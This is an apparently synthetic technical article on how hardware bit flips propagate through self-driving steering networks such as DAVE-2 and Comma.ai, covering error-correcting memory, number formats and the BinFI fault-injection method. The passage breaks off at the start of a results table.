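# Hardware Faults in Self-Driving Computers and Their Effect on End-to-End Steering Models

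## Self-driving computers and the faults that can strike them

A self-driving computer is the machine in a car that turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. It consists of ordinary silicon chips: general-purpose processors (CPUs), graphics processors (GPUs) and sometimes circuits designed for a single task. Chips occasionally suffer hardware faults, which are physical events that make a circuit hold or compute a wrong value. For example, a stray particle can deposit charge in a memory cell, or a wire can wear thin. In an office computer, a fault usually causes a crash or a damaged file, but in a car the wrong value can change the steering command.

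Much of the work of such a computer is the arithmetic of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites NVIDIA's Drive AGX Xavier, a chip for autonomous cars that performs 30 trillion operations per second on 30 watts. One wrong result usually changes nothing that a passenger would notice, but sometimes it turns the steering wheel. Most of the research on the subject tries to establish how often that happens and which errors are dangerous.

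### Modular and end-to-end driving

The older approach to driving software divides the task into modules. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical stack with five of them. Sensing collects and synchronises the sensor readings. Perception finds the objects around the car, tracks them and predicts where they will go (some designs make prediction a separate module). Localisation works out where the car is on a map. Planning looks for a collision-free path, and control smooths the resulting commands and sends them to the pedals and steering. Baidu's Apollo is a well-known example.

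An end-to-end model replaces most of that chain with one neural network that maps pixels to a steering angle or a path. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA (2020) argue that hand-designed interfaces throw away information that later stages need, and that a network trained on the whole task can learn what to pass along.

The choice between a modular stack and an end-to-end network also affects how easily hardware faults can be detected. The modules of a stack exchange data with known meanings, such as a list of cars and their positions, so a programmer can write checks on them. For example, a lorry that jumps forty metres between two frames is probably an error. Inside an end-to-end network there are only thousands of unlabelled numbers, and the first one with an obvious physical meaning is the output. Modular stacks are not necessarily safer, though.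 Their last modules handle few numbers and sit right next to the actuators, and Wan and colleagues found planning and control more sensitive to faults than the vision code in front of them.

Either way, the software runs in a loop. Jha, Cui and colleagues, in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, put its rate at roughly 10 to 100 cycles per second. After a wrong command, the software therefore issues another within about a tenth of a second, though that one may also be wrong.

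### DAVE-2 and the Comma.ai steering model

Two small end-to-end networks appear often in research on faults. The first is DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues built it at NVIDIA and used it to drive on public roads in New Jersey, as they describe in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored parameters called weights, adds up the products and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The results, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. DAVE-2 has nine layers. The first only rescales the pixel values. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image to pick out local patterns. Three of these use 5 × 5 grids and move two pixels at a time, and the other two use 3 × 3 grids and move one pixel at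 a time. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every input feeds every output, and they reduce the patterns to a single number. The network's input is a small camera image, which MIT AlphaPilot's *Imitation Learning Lab*, a teaching version of the network, gives as 66 by 200 pixels in three colour channels.

The model outputs 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. NVIDIA chose the inverse because the radius of a straight line is infinite, whereas 1/*r* passes smoothly through zero, from negative values for left turns to positive values for right turns. For a left turn with a radius of 200 metres, the output is −0.005.

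DAVE-2 has about 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections, so it uses each weight about a hundred times per image on average. A corrupted weight keeps distorting the computation for each frame until something overwrites it. A corrupted activation affects only one frame, or a thirtieth of a second at DAVE-2's speed, because the network computes new activations for each image.

To train the network, NVIDIA recorded what human drivers saw and how they steered, collecting about 72 hours of driving by March 2016. The team kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane and sampled ten frames per second. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the mean squared error, which is the average of (*ŷ* − *y*)² over all frames, where *ŷ* is the network's steering command and *y* is the human's. People seldom drift out of their lane, so the recordings alone had too few examples of how to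 get back. The engineers therefore added images from cameras to the left and right of the centre one, along with artificially shifted or rotated images, and paired each with a steering command that would bring the car back to its proper place in two seconds.

On a typical drive from the office in Holmdel, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Its adaptive cruise control controlled the speed. By mid-2020, PilotNet produced a path, which a separate controller turned into steering, and with one camera the system averaged about 500 km of motorway between human takeovers. Fault experiments on "Dave" concern the 2016 type of network, which has no such controller between its last layer and the steering command.

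The second network comes from comma.ai, a company that develops driver-assistance software. In 2016 it released 7.25 hours of driving data, recorded largely on highways. *Learning a Driving Simulator* (Santana and Hotz, 2016) describes the recordings, which combine windscreen-camera video, at 20 frames a second and 160 by 320 pixels, with a log of speed, steering angle and other readings. The introduction to the data, *the people's comma* (Biasini, Hotz and colleagues), offers a steering-angle predictor as one of two example experiments, and the training instructions, headed *Steering Angle model*, call the experiment similar to NVIDIA's. The Comma.ai model learned from about a tenth as much driving as DAVE-2. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), a later study of protection against faults, counts both networks among those "adopted in real-world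 vehicles". NVIDIA's road tests support this for DAVE-2, but comma.ai's own description presents its predictor only as an example for people trying out the dataset.

 

Copies of these networks differ too. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) calls its network "close to" NVIDIA's but lists an additional fully connected layer of 1152 × 1164 weights. That is about 1.34 million weights, five times as many as in all of DAVE-2. The versions in the fault studies also have different outputs. According to the range-restriction study, its Dave model gives the steering angle in radians, using an arctangent, and its Comma.ai model gives it in degrees.

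### What disturbs a chip

Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and send showers of neutrons to the ground. Neutrons have no charge, and most pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus, and the fragments leave a trail of loose charge. If enough of that charge collects at one transistor, a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging can do the same.

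Voltage dips cause timing errors. When many circuits switch at once, the supply voltage briefly sags and the transistors slow down. A signal then arrives after the clock tick at which the next circuit was due to record it, and that circuit records the old value. Ageing can cause the same error, because years of heat and current make transistors slower and metal wires thinner. Eventually a signal that used to arrive on time is late, or a connection breaks.

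These causes produce faults of different duration. A transient fault, or soft error, is a momentary disturbance that leaves the chip undamaged. A permanent fault is lasting damage that makes the circuit give wrong results every time the program uses it. Intermittent faults come and go in one spot, perhaps only when the chip is hot or the voltage is low, and often precede permanent damage. Jha and colleagues imitate transient and permanent faults in software. They corrupt the result of one executed instruction once to imitate a transient fault, and corrupt the result of every instruction of a chosen type to imitate a permanent one.

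Engineers also distinguish a fault from its consequences. The fault is the physical cause, the error is the wrong value it leaves in the machine, and a failure occurs when the machine's output is wrong. If a neutron flips a bit in a weight, the fault lasts less than a microsecond, but the error, such as a 3 that has become 67, remains until the computer reloads the weight. A failure occurs only if the error makes the steering command wrong, which may never happen. Many papers on the subject use "fault" and "error" interchangeably.

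### One missed bend, four causes

Imagine a car that approaches a left-hand bend and carries straight on. From the roadside there is no telling why.

The car may have turned too little because of a random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in a weight that made every steering command too small. The software may instead have had a bug, so that the network correctly output 0.09 radians, about five degrees, but the next program read the value as 0.09 degrees. The camera may also have frozen and kept sending an image of the straight road, in which case the computer steered correctly for a place the car had already left. Finally, everything may have worked as designed, and the network predicted the wrong steering angle for this bend.

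Mistakes of this last kind are fairly common in the history of these systems. When NVIDIA showed PilotNet in Las Vegas in 2017, the organisers changed the fences and banners around the test course shortly before the opening, and the car stopped keeping to its lanes even though its chips were working properly. The team fixed the problem by retraining the network on new images.

An investigator with the recorded camera frames could tell the cases apart by replaying them. If the camera froze, the frames will be wrong. If the frames are good and a second, healthy computer with the same software repeats the error, the cause is a bug or a mistake by the network, and reading the code should settle which. If the second computer steers correctly, the first one's hardware is suspect. A permanent fault will probably recur when the first computer replays the frames, but a transient fault will not recur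 once the weights have been reloaded, so it is hard to prove after an accident.

Chen and colleagues point out that developers can deal with design defects before the car is sold, while transient faults need protection as the car drives. Their study excludes faulty sensor inputs, and Jha and colleagues exclude both sensor faults and the mistakes a network makes when it is running correctly. The results of both studies therefore show how a car copes with faulty hardware, but not how well it drives otherwise.

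### Outcomes, failure rates and error-correcting memory

Most faults are masked, meaning they don't change the output, because the program overwrites the wrong value before reading it or a later calculation discards it. Other faults stop the program (a crash) or keep it running without finishing (a hang). Some cause a detected uncorrectable error, which the hardware or software detects but cannot repair, so the system has to restart or fall back on something else. The rest cause silent data corruption (SDC), in which the result is wrong and the system reports no error.

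Wan and colleagues consider crashes and hangs in autonomous machines recoverable, since the system can restart the process. They consider silent corruption more serious because it can turn a command to slow down into a command to accelerate. This seems right, but a restart is harmless only if the car can safely wait for it, and at 100 km/h the car travels nearly 28 metres every second. Jha and colleagues therefore assume a fallback system that keeps the car safe after a detected error.

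Studies must also define which outputs count as wrong. Chen and colleagues define silent corruption as any mismatch with a fault-free run. That definition is clear enough for a network that classifies traffic signs, but a steering angle can differ from the fault-free run by only a hundredth of a degree. Each steering study therefore sets its own error threshold, and its percentages are hard to interpret without knowing that threshold.

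Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. A chip rated at 100 FIT is therefore very unlikely to fail in any one car, but a million cars that each drive an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year and would have about 36 failures. If the failure of any one part brings down the system, the rates of the parts add up. The rate also depends on which event is counted, because bit flips in a chip are far more frequent than silent corruptions that reach its output.

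The standard defence for memory is an error-correcting code, or ECC. The memory stores extra check bits with each word of data, and each check bit records whether a particular selection of the bits contains an even or odd number of ones. On reading, the hardware works the checks out again. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of checks that disagree gives its position, and the hardware flips it back. To point to any single position among *m* data bits and *k* check bits, or to report that all is well, the code needs 2^*k* ≥ *m* + *k* + 1. For 64 data bits that makes seven check bits. An eighth lets the hardware recognise two flips in the same word, though not repair them. Engineers call this a SECDED code, for "single error correction, double error detection". (Parity, a cheaper relative with one check bit, notices a single flip and can repair nothing.)

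SECDED corrects one flipped bit and detects two as an uncorrectable error. Three flipped bits can look the same as one, in which case the hardware flips a correct bit and reports a successful correction. The more important gap is that ECC protects a value only once the memory stores it. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory computes valid check bits for the wrong number, and ECC detects no error.

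The fault studies therefore concentrate on calculation. Chen and colleagues, Jha and colleagues and Wan and colleagues all assume that codes protect main memory and caches, and place their faults in the processor. Chen and colleagues also treat the register file, the processor's small store of working values, as protected, but Jha and colleagues include it among the places where a fault can strike.

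## How one flipped bit becomes a wrong steering angle

A chip stores every weight and activation as a string of bits, and the number format determines how much each bit affects the value. Some flips change a value by less than ordinary rounding does, while others make it many orders of magnitude larger. Later layers may erase the error, pass it on or spread it to thousands of other values.

### What one bit is worth

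In a fixed-point format, the binary point always sits in the same place. Chen and colleagues ran their steering experiments in a 32-bit version with one sign bit, 21 bits for the whole-number part and 10 for the fraction. The lowest bit is worth 2^−10, or about 0.001. Each bit to its left is worth twice as much as the one before, up to 2^20, which is 1,048,576. A flip adds or subtracts exactly what the bit is worth. An activation of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.501 if the lowest bit flips, and 1,048,576.5 if the highest whole-number bit does. (The sign bit is worse still. In the usual encoding of negative numbers, it shifts the value by about 2.1 million.)

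Floating point works like scientific notation. The 32-bit version has a sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that hold a whole number *e*, and 23 bits for a fraction *f* between 0 and 1. The value is

(−1)^*s* × (1 + *f*) × 2^(*e* − 127)

For 0.5, *f* is 0 and *e* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the leading 0 of the exponent flips, *e* rises by 128 to 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. If the last fraction bit flips instead, the value rises by about 0.00000006.

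The effect of a flip also depends on the original value. Numbers between −2 and 2 have a 0 in the top exponent bit, so flipping it usually makes them enormous, infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result. An exact zero becomes only 2. Numbers of magnitude 2 or more have a 1 in that bit, and the flip shrinks them almost to nothing. Most values in a network lie close to zero, so flipping this bit more often enlarges a value than shrinks it, and enlarging does more harm.

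The table shows what happens to a stored 0.5 in several formats.

| Format | Highest bit below the sign flips | Lowest bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit fixed point, 10 fraction bits | 1,048,576.5 | 0.501 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 26 fraction bits | 16.5 | 0.50000001 |
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.50000006 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 of them exponent) | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.504 |
| 16-bit floating point (5 exponent bits) | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
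| 8-bit floating point (4 exponent bits) | 128 | 0.5625 |
| 8-bit integer, scaled to cover −2 to 2 | 1.51 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit floating point (2 exponent bits) | 3 | 0 |

In an early study, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) measured how number format affects a whole network's sensitivity to bit flips. They simulated four image classifiers on a chip built for neural networks, flipped bits in the latches (the small storage elements inside the arithmetic units), and counted how often the top-ranked label changed. The classifiers, including AlexNet from 2012, are long out of date, but the arithmetic is still current. In AlexNet, 7.19% of flips changed the label in fixed point with 10 fraction bits, compared with 0.38% in 32-bit floating point. With 26 fraction bits, the fixed-point rate fell to about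 0.03%.

Floating point did better than the first fixed-point format, even though its worst flip is much larger, because fewer of its bits are dangerous. An error of a million is already enough to change a label, so making it larger adds little. In floating point, Li and colleagues found harm only from flips in the high exponent bits, and mostly when a 0 became a 1. In fixed point with 10 fraction bits, 22 of the 32 bits are worth 1 or more.

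A shorter number format doesn't help if it keeps a wide range. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* also tested 16-bit fixed point, with 14 bits for the whole-number part. The highest bits still represented values in the thousands, and an average of 15.11% of faults corrupted the output across eight unprotected networks.

### Eight bits and fewer

Chips for cars now also compute in smaller number formats. Tesla's 2019 self-driving chip multiplies 8-bit integers, and NVIDIA's DRIVE Thor supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating point as well.

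An 8-bit integer format represents each value as a whole number from −128 to 127 times a scale *s* that many values share. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets *s* to the largest weight in a group divided by 127. If that weight is 0.5, *s* is about 0.004, and the chip stores a weight of 0.1 as 25. Flipping the highest bit below the sign turns 25 into 89, so the weight becomes 0.35. Flipping the sign bit instead turns 25 into −103, so the weight becomes −0.41. A single flip can change a weight by at most 128 × *s*, which is about the size of the largest weight in its group, and cannot produce infinity or NaN.

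The same holds for stored activations. If a layer's 8-bit format covers values from −*B* to *B*, a flip in the top bit shifts the activation by *B*, and a flip in the next bit shifts it by half of *B* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022, *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*). A few unusually large activations widen the range the format has to cover, which makes every flip in the layer more harmful.

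This limit applies to the stored numbers but not to the sums computed from them. The chip design in *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in a 24-bit accumulator. Flipping the highest bit below the accumulator's sign changes the sum by 4,194,304, while the product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384. The chip later converts the sum back to eight bits, which caps the error but may still leave the result at the edge of the layer's range. In *CREATE*'s circuit analysis, voltage dips caused the most timing errors in the high bits, because a carry has to pass through all the lower bits to reach them. Experiments that flip each bit with equal probability probably understate the harm from such faults.

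The scale is also a weak point because it applies to a whole group of weights, so a flip in its exponent would enlarge or shrink the entire group. Gao and colleagues left the scales and activations intact in their tests, so their results for 8-bit weights don't show the effect of such a flip.

### Through the layers

Suppose a bit flip in one of DAVE-2's early layers changes an activation from 0.5 to 1,024.5. The next convolution multiplies that activation by a weight, adds the result to other, correct products and stores the sum. If the weight is 0.05, the sum is too high by 0.05 × 1,024, or about 51.

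But the sum is only one of many that use the faulty activation. DAVE-2's second convolution has 36 sets of weights, each applied as a 5 × 5 grid that moves two pixels at a time. Up to nine positions of each grid cover any given activation, so the error spreads to up to 324 results, though it is smaller in each one than in the activation itself.

Whether an error grows between layers depends on its size relative to the correct values. Huang and colleagues treat activations (*x*), weights (*w*) and errors (Δ) as random numbers centred on zero. If each sum has *m* products, the variance of the next layer's activations is about *m* × var(*x*) × var(*w*), and the variance of its errors is about *m* × var(Δ) × var(*w*). Dividing the error variance by the activation variance cancels *m* and var(*w*), so the error keeps about the same size relative to the correct values from layer to layer. The derivation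 leaves out the non-linear functions between layers, which account for most of the error masking.

The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the correct sum was −3 and the error lowers it to −54, the output is still zero and the error disappears. If the correct sum was 2 and the error lowers it to −49, the output is zero instead of 2, so the error shrinks from 51 to 2. An error that raises a positive sum passes through in full, because ReLU has no upper limit.

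Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so it similarly discards an error that makes a small value smaller. But if an error makes a value the largest of its group, it replaces the correct maximum. A fault just after pooling can do more damage. In an example from the range-restriction study, a flip turns a pooled value of 2 into 1,026. Every set of weights in the next convolution is applied to that value, so all of their outputs are wrong.

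In AlexNet, with 16-bit floating point, Li and colleagues found that ReLU and pooling masked 84.36% of faults before they reached the last layer. Of the faults that reached it, about 5.5% changed the ranking of the labels. After each of its first two convolutions, AlexNet also has an unusual layer that scales every value according to its neighbours. This dampened large errors, and faults in those two convolutions seldom changed the label. ConvNet, a small classifier with three convolutions and no such layer, had the highest error rate of the four networks.

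DAVE-2 has even fewer of these defences because it has no pooling layers and does not rescale values between layers. Many newer convolutional networks use batch normalisation, but Chen and colleagues point out that after training it only multiplies values by one constant and adds another. It therefore shrinks an error only if it shrinks the correct values too.

In convolution, ReLU and pooling, a larger input error generally produces an output error at least as large as a smaller one would, which is why the dangerous bits are clustered among the high-order bits of each number. Exceptions occur when an error reaches the output along two paths and cancels itself. Chen and colleagues give the function 2 × max(*x* − 1, 0) − max(*x*, 0), where, starting from *x* = 0, an input error of 2 has no effect but an error of 0.5 shifts the output by 0.5. They found such cases mostly among small errors.

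A real particle strike can corrupt more than one bit. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, by Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues (2024), draws on neutron-beam experiments in which one fault could corrupt a whole row, column or block of a layer's output. The team simulated these patterns in a convolutional network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Only about 1% of the faults left the output exactly unchanged. Most did little harm, but 19% on synthetic images and 23% on real ones changed at least 1% of the pixels or made a whole class of object appear or vanish. Single-bit experiments may therefore make masking look more common than it is on a real chip.

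### Why a steering angle is different from a label

A network that recognises traffic signs ends with a score for each kind of sign, and the highest score wins. If "stop" has 9 points and "yield" has 6, an error of 2 in either score doesn't change the result, because the scores are 3 points apart.

A steering network outputs a single number rather than choosing the highest of several scores, so any error in that number changes the steering. If the last layer's sum is wrong by 2 and the output is in degrees, the steering is wrong by 2 degrees. An error that small may be harmless, but in one test in the range-restriction study, a single fault changed the steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees. The effect of an error also depends on the output's unit. The original DAVE-2 outputs the inverse of the turning radius, so on a straight road an error of 0.02 becomes a command to turn with a radius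 of 50 metres.

The last step of the Dave model in the fault studies takes the arctangent of a sum, *z*, to get the steering angle. The angle is 0 degrees when *z* is 0 and 45 degrees when *z* is 1, so an error of 1 in *z* on a straight road turns the steering by 45 degrees. In a model that outputs degrees directly, like Comma.ai's, the same error turns it by 1 degree.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the sums in a degree model are naturally larger. A 5-degree steering angle requires a *z* of 5 in the degree model but only 0.087 in the arctangent model. In fixed point, however, flipping a given bit changes *z* by the same amount in both models. With 10 fraction bits and a correct *z* of 0, a flip in any of 25 of the 32 bits changes the arctangent model's steering angle by more than 5 degrees, compared with 19 bits in the degree model.

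The arctangent also limits large errors, because its output never passes 90 degrees in either direction. If *z* is wrong by a million, the arctangent model outputs almost exactly 90 degrees, while the degree model outputs about a million degrees. The second command is easier to reject because any check on the steering range would catch it, whereas a false command of 45 degrees could pass for a real one.

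In the Dave model, an error in *z* changes the steering most on the steep part of the arctangent curve, around zero, where the steering usually is on a fairly straight road. At the curve's flat ends, a rise in *z* from 10 to 11 moves the steering by only half a degree. The range-restriction study attributes the model's sensitivity to those flat ends, the arctangent's horizontal asymptotes, but that explanation seems backwards.

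The team's measurements fit this explanation. They retrained Dave to output degrees, which cut its average steering error without faults from 3.15 to 2.65 degrees. Without protection, the degree model was no more resistant to faults than the arctangent model. Averaged over four error thresholds, 22.54% of faults caused a wrong angle in the degree model, compared with 20.42% in the arctangent model. The degree model did better only after the team clipped extreme values inside both networks. Clipping turns large errors into small ones, which an arctangent magnifies. With clipping, 2.23% of faults shifted the steering by more than 120 degrees in the degree model, compared with 4.01% in the arctangent model.

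### One frame or every frame

At DAVE-2's 30 images a second, a corrupted weight takes part in 1,800 steering commands a minute, and a corrupted activation in just one.

DAVE-2's first convolution slides each grid of weights over 3,038 positions in an image, so one wrong weight affects 3,038 results, which form a complete map of a visual pattern, such as edges at a certain angle. A wrong weight in a fully connected layer affects only one product per image. In both cases, the size of the error also depends on the activations the weight is multiplied by, so it varies with the scene and may be close to zero on some images.

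The small buffers inside a chip, which hold copies of weights and activations for repeated use, fall between these cases. Li and colleagues treat them separately because a calculation may read a value in a buffer many times, but reads a value in an arithmetic latch only once. A corrupted weight in a buffer can therefore spoil many results, but only until the chip fetches a fresh copy from main memory.

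Error-correcting memory would repair a single flipped bit in a weight, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits at a time in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Such memory would normally still detect the two flips if both were in the same word. The results therefore apply to computers without error-correcting memory, or to ones that keep using the corrupted data after detecting the error.

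### Transformers, robot policies and a current driving model

Many newer driving models use transformers in place of some or all of the convolutions. A transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. It then updates each patch's numbers using information from the others, in a step called attention. An error in one patch can therefore spread to the whole image in a single layer, whereas a convolution spreads it only to neighbouring positions.

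The proportions always add up to 100%, which limits the effect of some errors. If four patches have equal scores, each contributes 25%. An error of 10 in one score raises that patch's share to 99.99%, and an error of a million can hardly raise it further. The network then uses almost only that patch, which may be the wrong one, but the patch's values are still correct.

Transformers also normalise their activations separately for each input, by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. For example, the four values −1, 1, −1 and 1 have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If a fault turns the last one into 101, the average becomes 25 and the spread about 44. After normalisation the values are −0.59, −0.55, −0.59 and 1.73. The error is much smaller, but the difference between the correct values has nearly vanished. Real layers have thousands of values, so it takes a larger error to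 have the same effect.

Xie and colleagues observed the effect in an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A large language model plans the agent's tasks, and a smaller transformer controls it by choosing each action. Both run on 8-bit integers, and the researchers flipped random bits in the results of their matrix multiplications. The planner began to fail at about 2 errors per 100 million bits, while the controller began to fail at about 1 error per 10,000 bits, a rate 5,000 times higher. The planner normally has a few activations far larger than the rest, and its parts just before a normalisation step were the most vulnerable to errors. In one example, a single error moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93. In the controller, whose activations are more even, the spread changed only from 7.05 to 7.21.

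Timing also explains part of the gap. The agent follows one plan for hundreds of steps, so an error in the plan can affect all of them, whereas the controller makes a new decision at every step and can correct the last one. A car might show a similar difference if a slow language model set its route through a junction and a fast network did the steering. The study's error rates don't carry over to ordinary driving, because it concerns chips deliberately run at low voltage to save power.

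Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Gao and colleagues tested four of them, with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, on simulated robot arms. In one 8-bit model, 300 random flips in the weights changed the commanded movement by only about 0.004, compared with a typical movement of 0.8. With another model, the simulated arm completed 80% of its tasks after 300 random flips and 88% without them. Five other random selections of bits gave an average of 90%, so the drop was probably chance. A real arm succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with changes equivalent to 100 random flips, and in 14 of 20 without them. These tests are severe, because a neutron strike usually flips one bit or a few.

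The result depends heavily on the number format. When the first of these models ran in bfloat16 instead, flipping the top exponent bit of one deliberately chosen weight moved the command by 0.306, or 38% of its usual size. Ten or more random flips produced NaNs, and the model stopped giving usable commands.

Storing weights in 8 bits does not make all of them safe either. When the researchers chose the bits for maximum harm, one to five flips reduced success to zero in models that output a movement directly or pick it from 256 steps per joint. Models that start from random noise and refine it into a movement over ten rounds needed about 100 to 300 flips. Storing the weights in 4 bits did not help. One model that failed after three chosen flips in 8-bit form failed after two in 4-bit form. A random fault is very unlikely to hit such a combination of bits.

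Zhao and colleagues tested Supercombo, the network in comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot. It predicts lane lines, the vehicle ahead and a path for the car. Its last layers are simple weighted sums, which they note cannot mask an error from earlier layers. In simulated drives with 32-bit floating-point weights, the car left its lane in 1% of runs with two random bit flips, the same as without faults. When a search chose the two flips for maximum harm, the figure rose to 68%, although the flips still occurred at random times.

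The search nearly always chose exponent or sign bits. The random trials flipped only sign bits, which can reverse a weight but never enlarge it, so the 1% may understate the risk from random flips that hit exponent bits. The team also tested a redesigned version of Supercombo with 16-bit weights. Chosen flips at the riskiest moments made the car leave its lane in half the runs, compared with none of the runs without faults.

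Some driving models also carry a memory from one image to the next, so an error in an activation can persist across images, as an error in a weight does. If a model keeps 90% of its old memory at each step, an error in that memory fades to 12% of its original size after 20 images, or one second at 20 images per second. If the model instead stores its results from the last two seconds, a wrong entry stays for the full two seconds. Zhao and colleagues corrupted only weights, so their experiments do not show how long such an error affects the steering.

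None of these three studies flips bits in a vision-language-action model that drives a car, but the equipment for such a test exists. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a rig that runs driving software on real hardware in a simulated world, flips bits in its CPU and GPU registers, and lets the errors spread through the rest of the driving computation.

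## Counting the critical bits in two steering networks

In 2019, Chen and colleagues simulated about 12.4 million bit flips in parts of the Dave and Comma.ai steering networks to measure directly how many bits are dangerous. They call a bit critical if flipping it makes the output wrong, which for a steering network means changing the steering angle by more than a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 5 degrees, 53% of the tested bits in Dave and 42% in Comma.ai were critical. These percentages are high in large part because of the number format and the choice of layers.

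### Injecting faults in software

The team injected faults in software, so the experiments needed no neutron beam or car. The networks ran in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, which represents a network as a graph of operators, such as a convolution, an addition or a ReLU. The team's fault-injection tool, TensorFI, copies that graph. The copied operators compute the same results as the originals but can also corrupt them, for example by flipping one bit or substituting a random number. TensorFI then compares the output with that of a golden run, a run on the same image without a fault.

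The tool corrupts only an operator's finished result. A particle that strikes a multiplier halfway through a convolution may cause a different pattern of errors, so the experiments test how well the network tolerates wrong numbers rather than how any particular chip behaves.

Injecting faults is also slow. In *TensorFI*, Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) found that 50 Comma.ai predictions took 0.3 seconds normally and 46 seconds with a bit flip in each. At that speed, one machine would need nearly three months to test the 8.1 million Comma.ai bits one by one.

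### Exhaustive, random and binary search

Exhaustive injection flips every bit in turn, so it misses nothing, but it is impractical for large networks. For VGG16, a much larger image classifier, Chen and colleagues estimated that it would take more than 276,525 hours, or 31 years, to test a single operator on a single image.

Random injection flips a sample of the bits, and 10,000 random flips are enough to estimate a critical share near 50% to within about one percentage point. The team recommends this method to anyone who needs only the overall share. An engineer who wants to protect only the critical bits also has to know where they are, which a sample doesn't show.

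In the tests, random injection with as many trials as there were bits found only about 63% of the critical ones. The team attributes this to repeated draws and to the clustering of critical bits, but repetition alone explains it. After *N* random draws from *N* bits, the chance that a given bit has never been drawn is (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 37%, whether or not the critical bits are clustered.

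BinFI, short for binary fault injection, finds the critical bits with fewer trials. It relies on approximate monotonicity, the tendency of larger errors at the fault to cause larger errors at the output. If EP(*x*) is the change in the output caused by an error *x*, the assumption is

|EP(*x*)| ≥ |EP(*y*)| whenever *x* > *y* > 0 or *x* < *y* < 0

If the assumption holds, the bits where a flip is critical are all higher than the bits where a flip is harmless. The program can therefore look for the boundary by binary search, halving the range of bits left to check with each test.

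Changing a 0 bit to 1 increases a positive number, and changing a 1 bit to 0 decreases it. The two changes may affect the network differently, so BinFI searches the 0 bits and the 1 bits separately.

The team's fixed-point format has 21 whole-number bits and 10 fraction bits below the sign bit. An activation of 2.5, for example, is 10.1 in binary, so two of these 31 bits are ones and 29 are zeros. If each unit of error in this activation moves the steering by 0.05 degrees and the threshold is 5 degrees, only errors above 100 are critical. The search begins with the middle zero.

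| Test | Bit flipped | Value becomes | Steering error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 0 worth 64 | 66.5 | 3.2° | harmless, try a higher bit |
| 2 | the 0 worth 16,384 | 16,386.5 | 819.2° | critical, try a lower bit |
| 3 | the 0 worth 1,024 | 1,026.5 | 51.2° | critical, try a lower bit |
| 4 | the 0 worth 256 | 258.5 | 12.8° | critical, try a lower bit |
| 5 | the 0 worth 128 | 130.5 | 6.4° | critical, boundary found |
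| 6 | the 1 worth 2 | 0.5 | 0.1° | harmless, and so is the smaller 1 |

Six tests show that the 14 bits worth 128 or more are critical and the other 17 are not. Exhaustive injection would have needed 31 tests, so BinFI needs about four fifths fewer. The team measured a similar reduction on the traffic-sign classifier, where BinFI needed 87,993 trials per image and exhaustive injection needed 448,384. The reduction is larger for longer numbers, because doubling the number of bits adds only about one test per value.

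BinFI saves less work if an engineer wants to compare several thresholds. Exhaustive injection records the steering angle after every flip, so the engineer can apply any threshold to those records later. BinFI finds the boundary for only one threshold at a time, so testing three could take up to three fifths as much work as the exhaustive run.

### Where the search goes wrong

The team checked BinFI against exhaustive injection on the same bits. On average, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits (recall), and 99.63% of the bits it labelled critical were critical (precision). The lowest recall for a steering network was 98.71%, for Comma.ai at a threshold of 30 degrees, which left about 34,600 critical bits undiscovered.

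BinFI misses critical bits when a large error cancels out before it reaches the output, because the search then wrongly rules out smaller errors too. This is rare in networks built from convolutions and ReLU, but more of a problem in the original AlexNet, which has rescaling layers. BinFI still found 98.8% of the critical bits in AlexNet, but its precision fell to 76.4%, so almost a quarter of the bits it flagged were harmless. Transformers also rescale their activations, so BinFI might do worse on many newer driving models than on the two networks from 2016.

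### Ten images and a few layers

Both steering networks processed dashcam images recorded around Rancho Palos Verdes and San Pedro in California. The team used ten images per network and checked that the network steered correctly on them when no fault was present. In each network, they picked one operator of each type, such as one convolution out of several, and flipped every bit of its result, one bit per run. They left the weights intact because they assumed that memory is protected.

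| Network and threshold | Critical bits | Tested bits | Critical share | Recall of BinFI |
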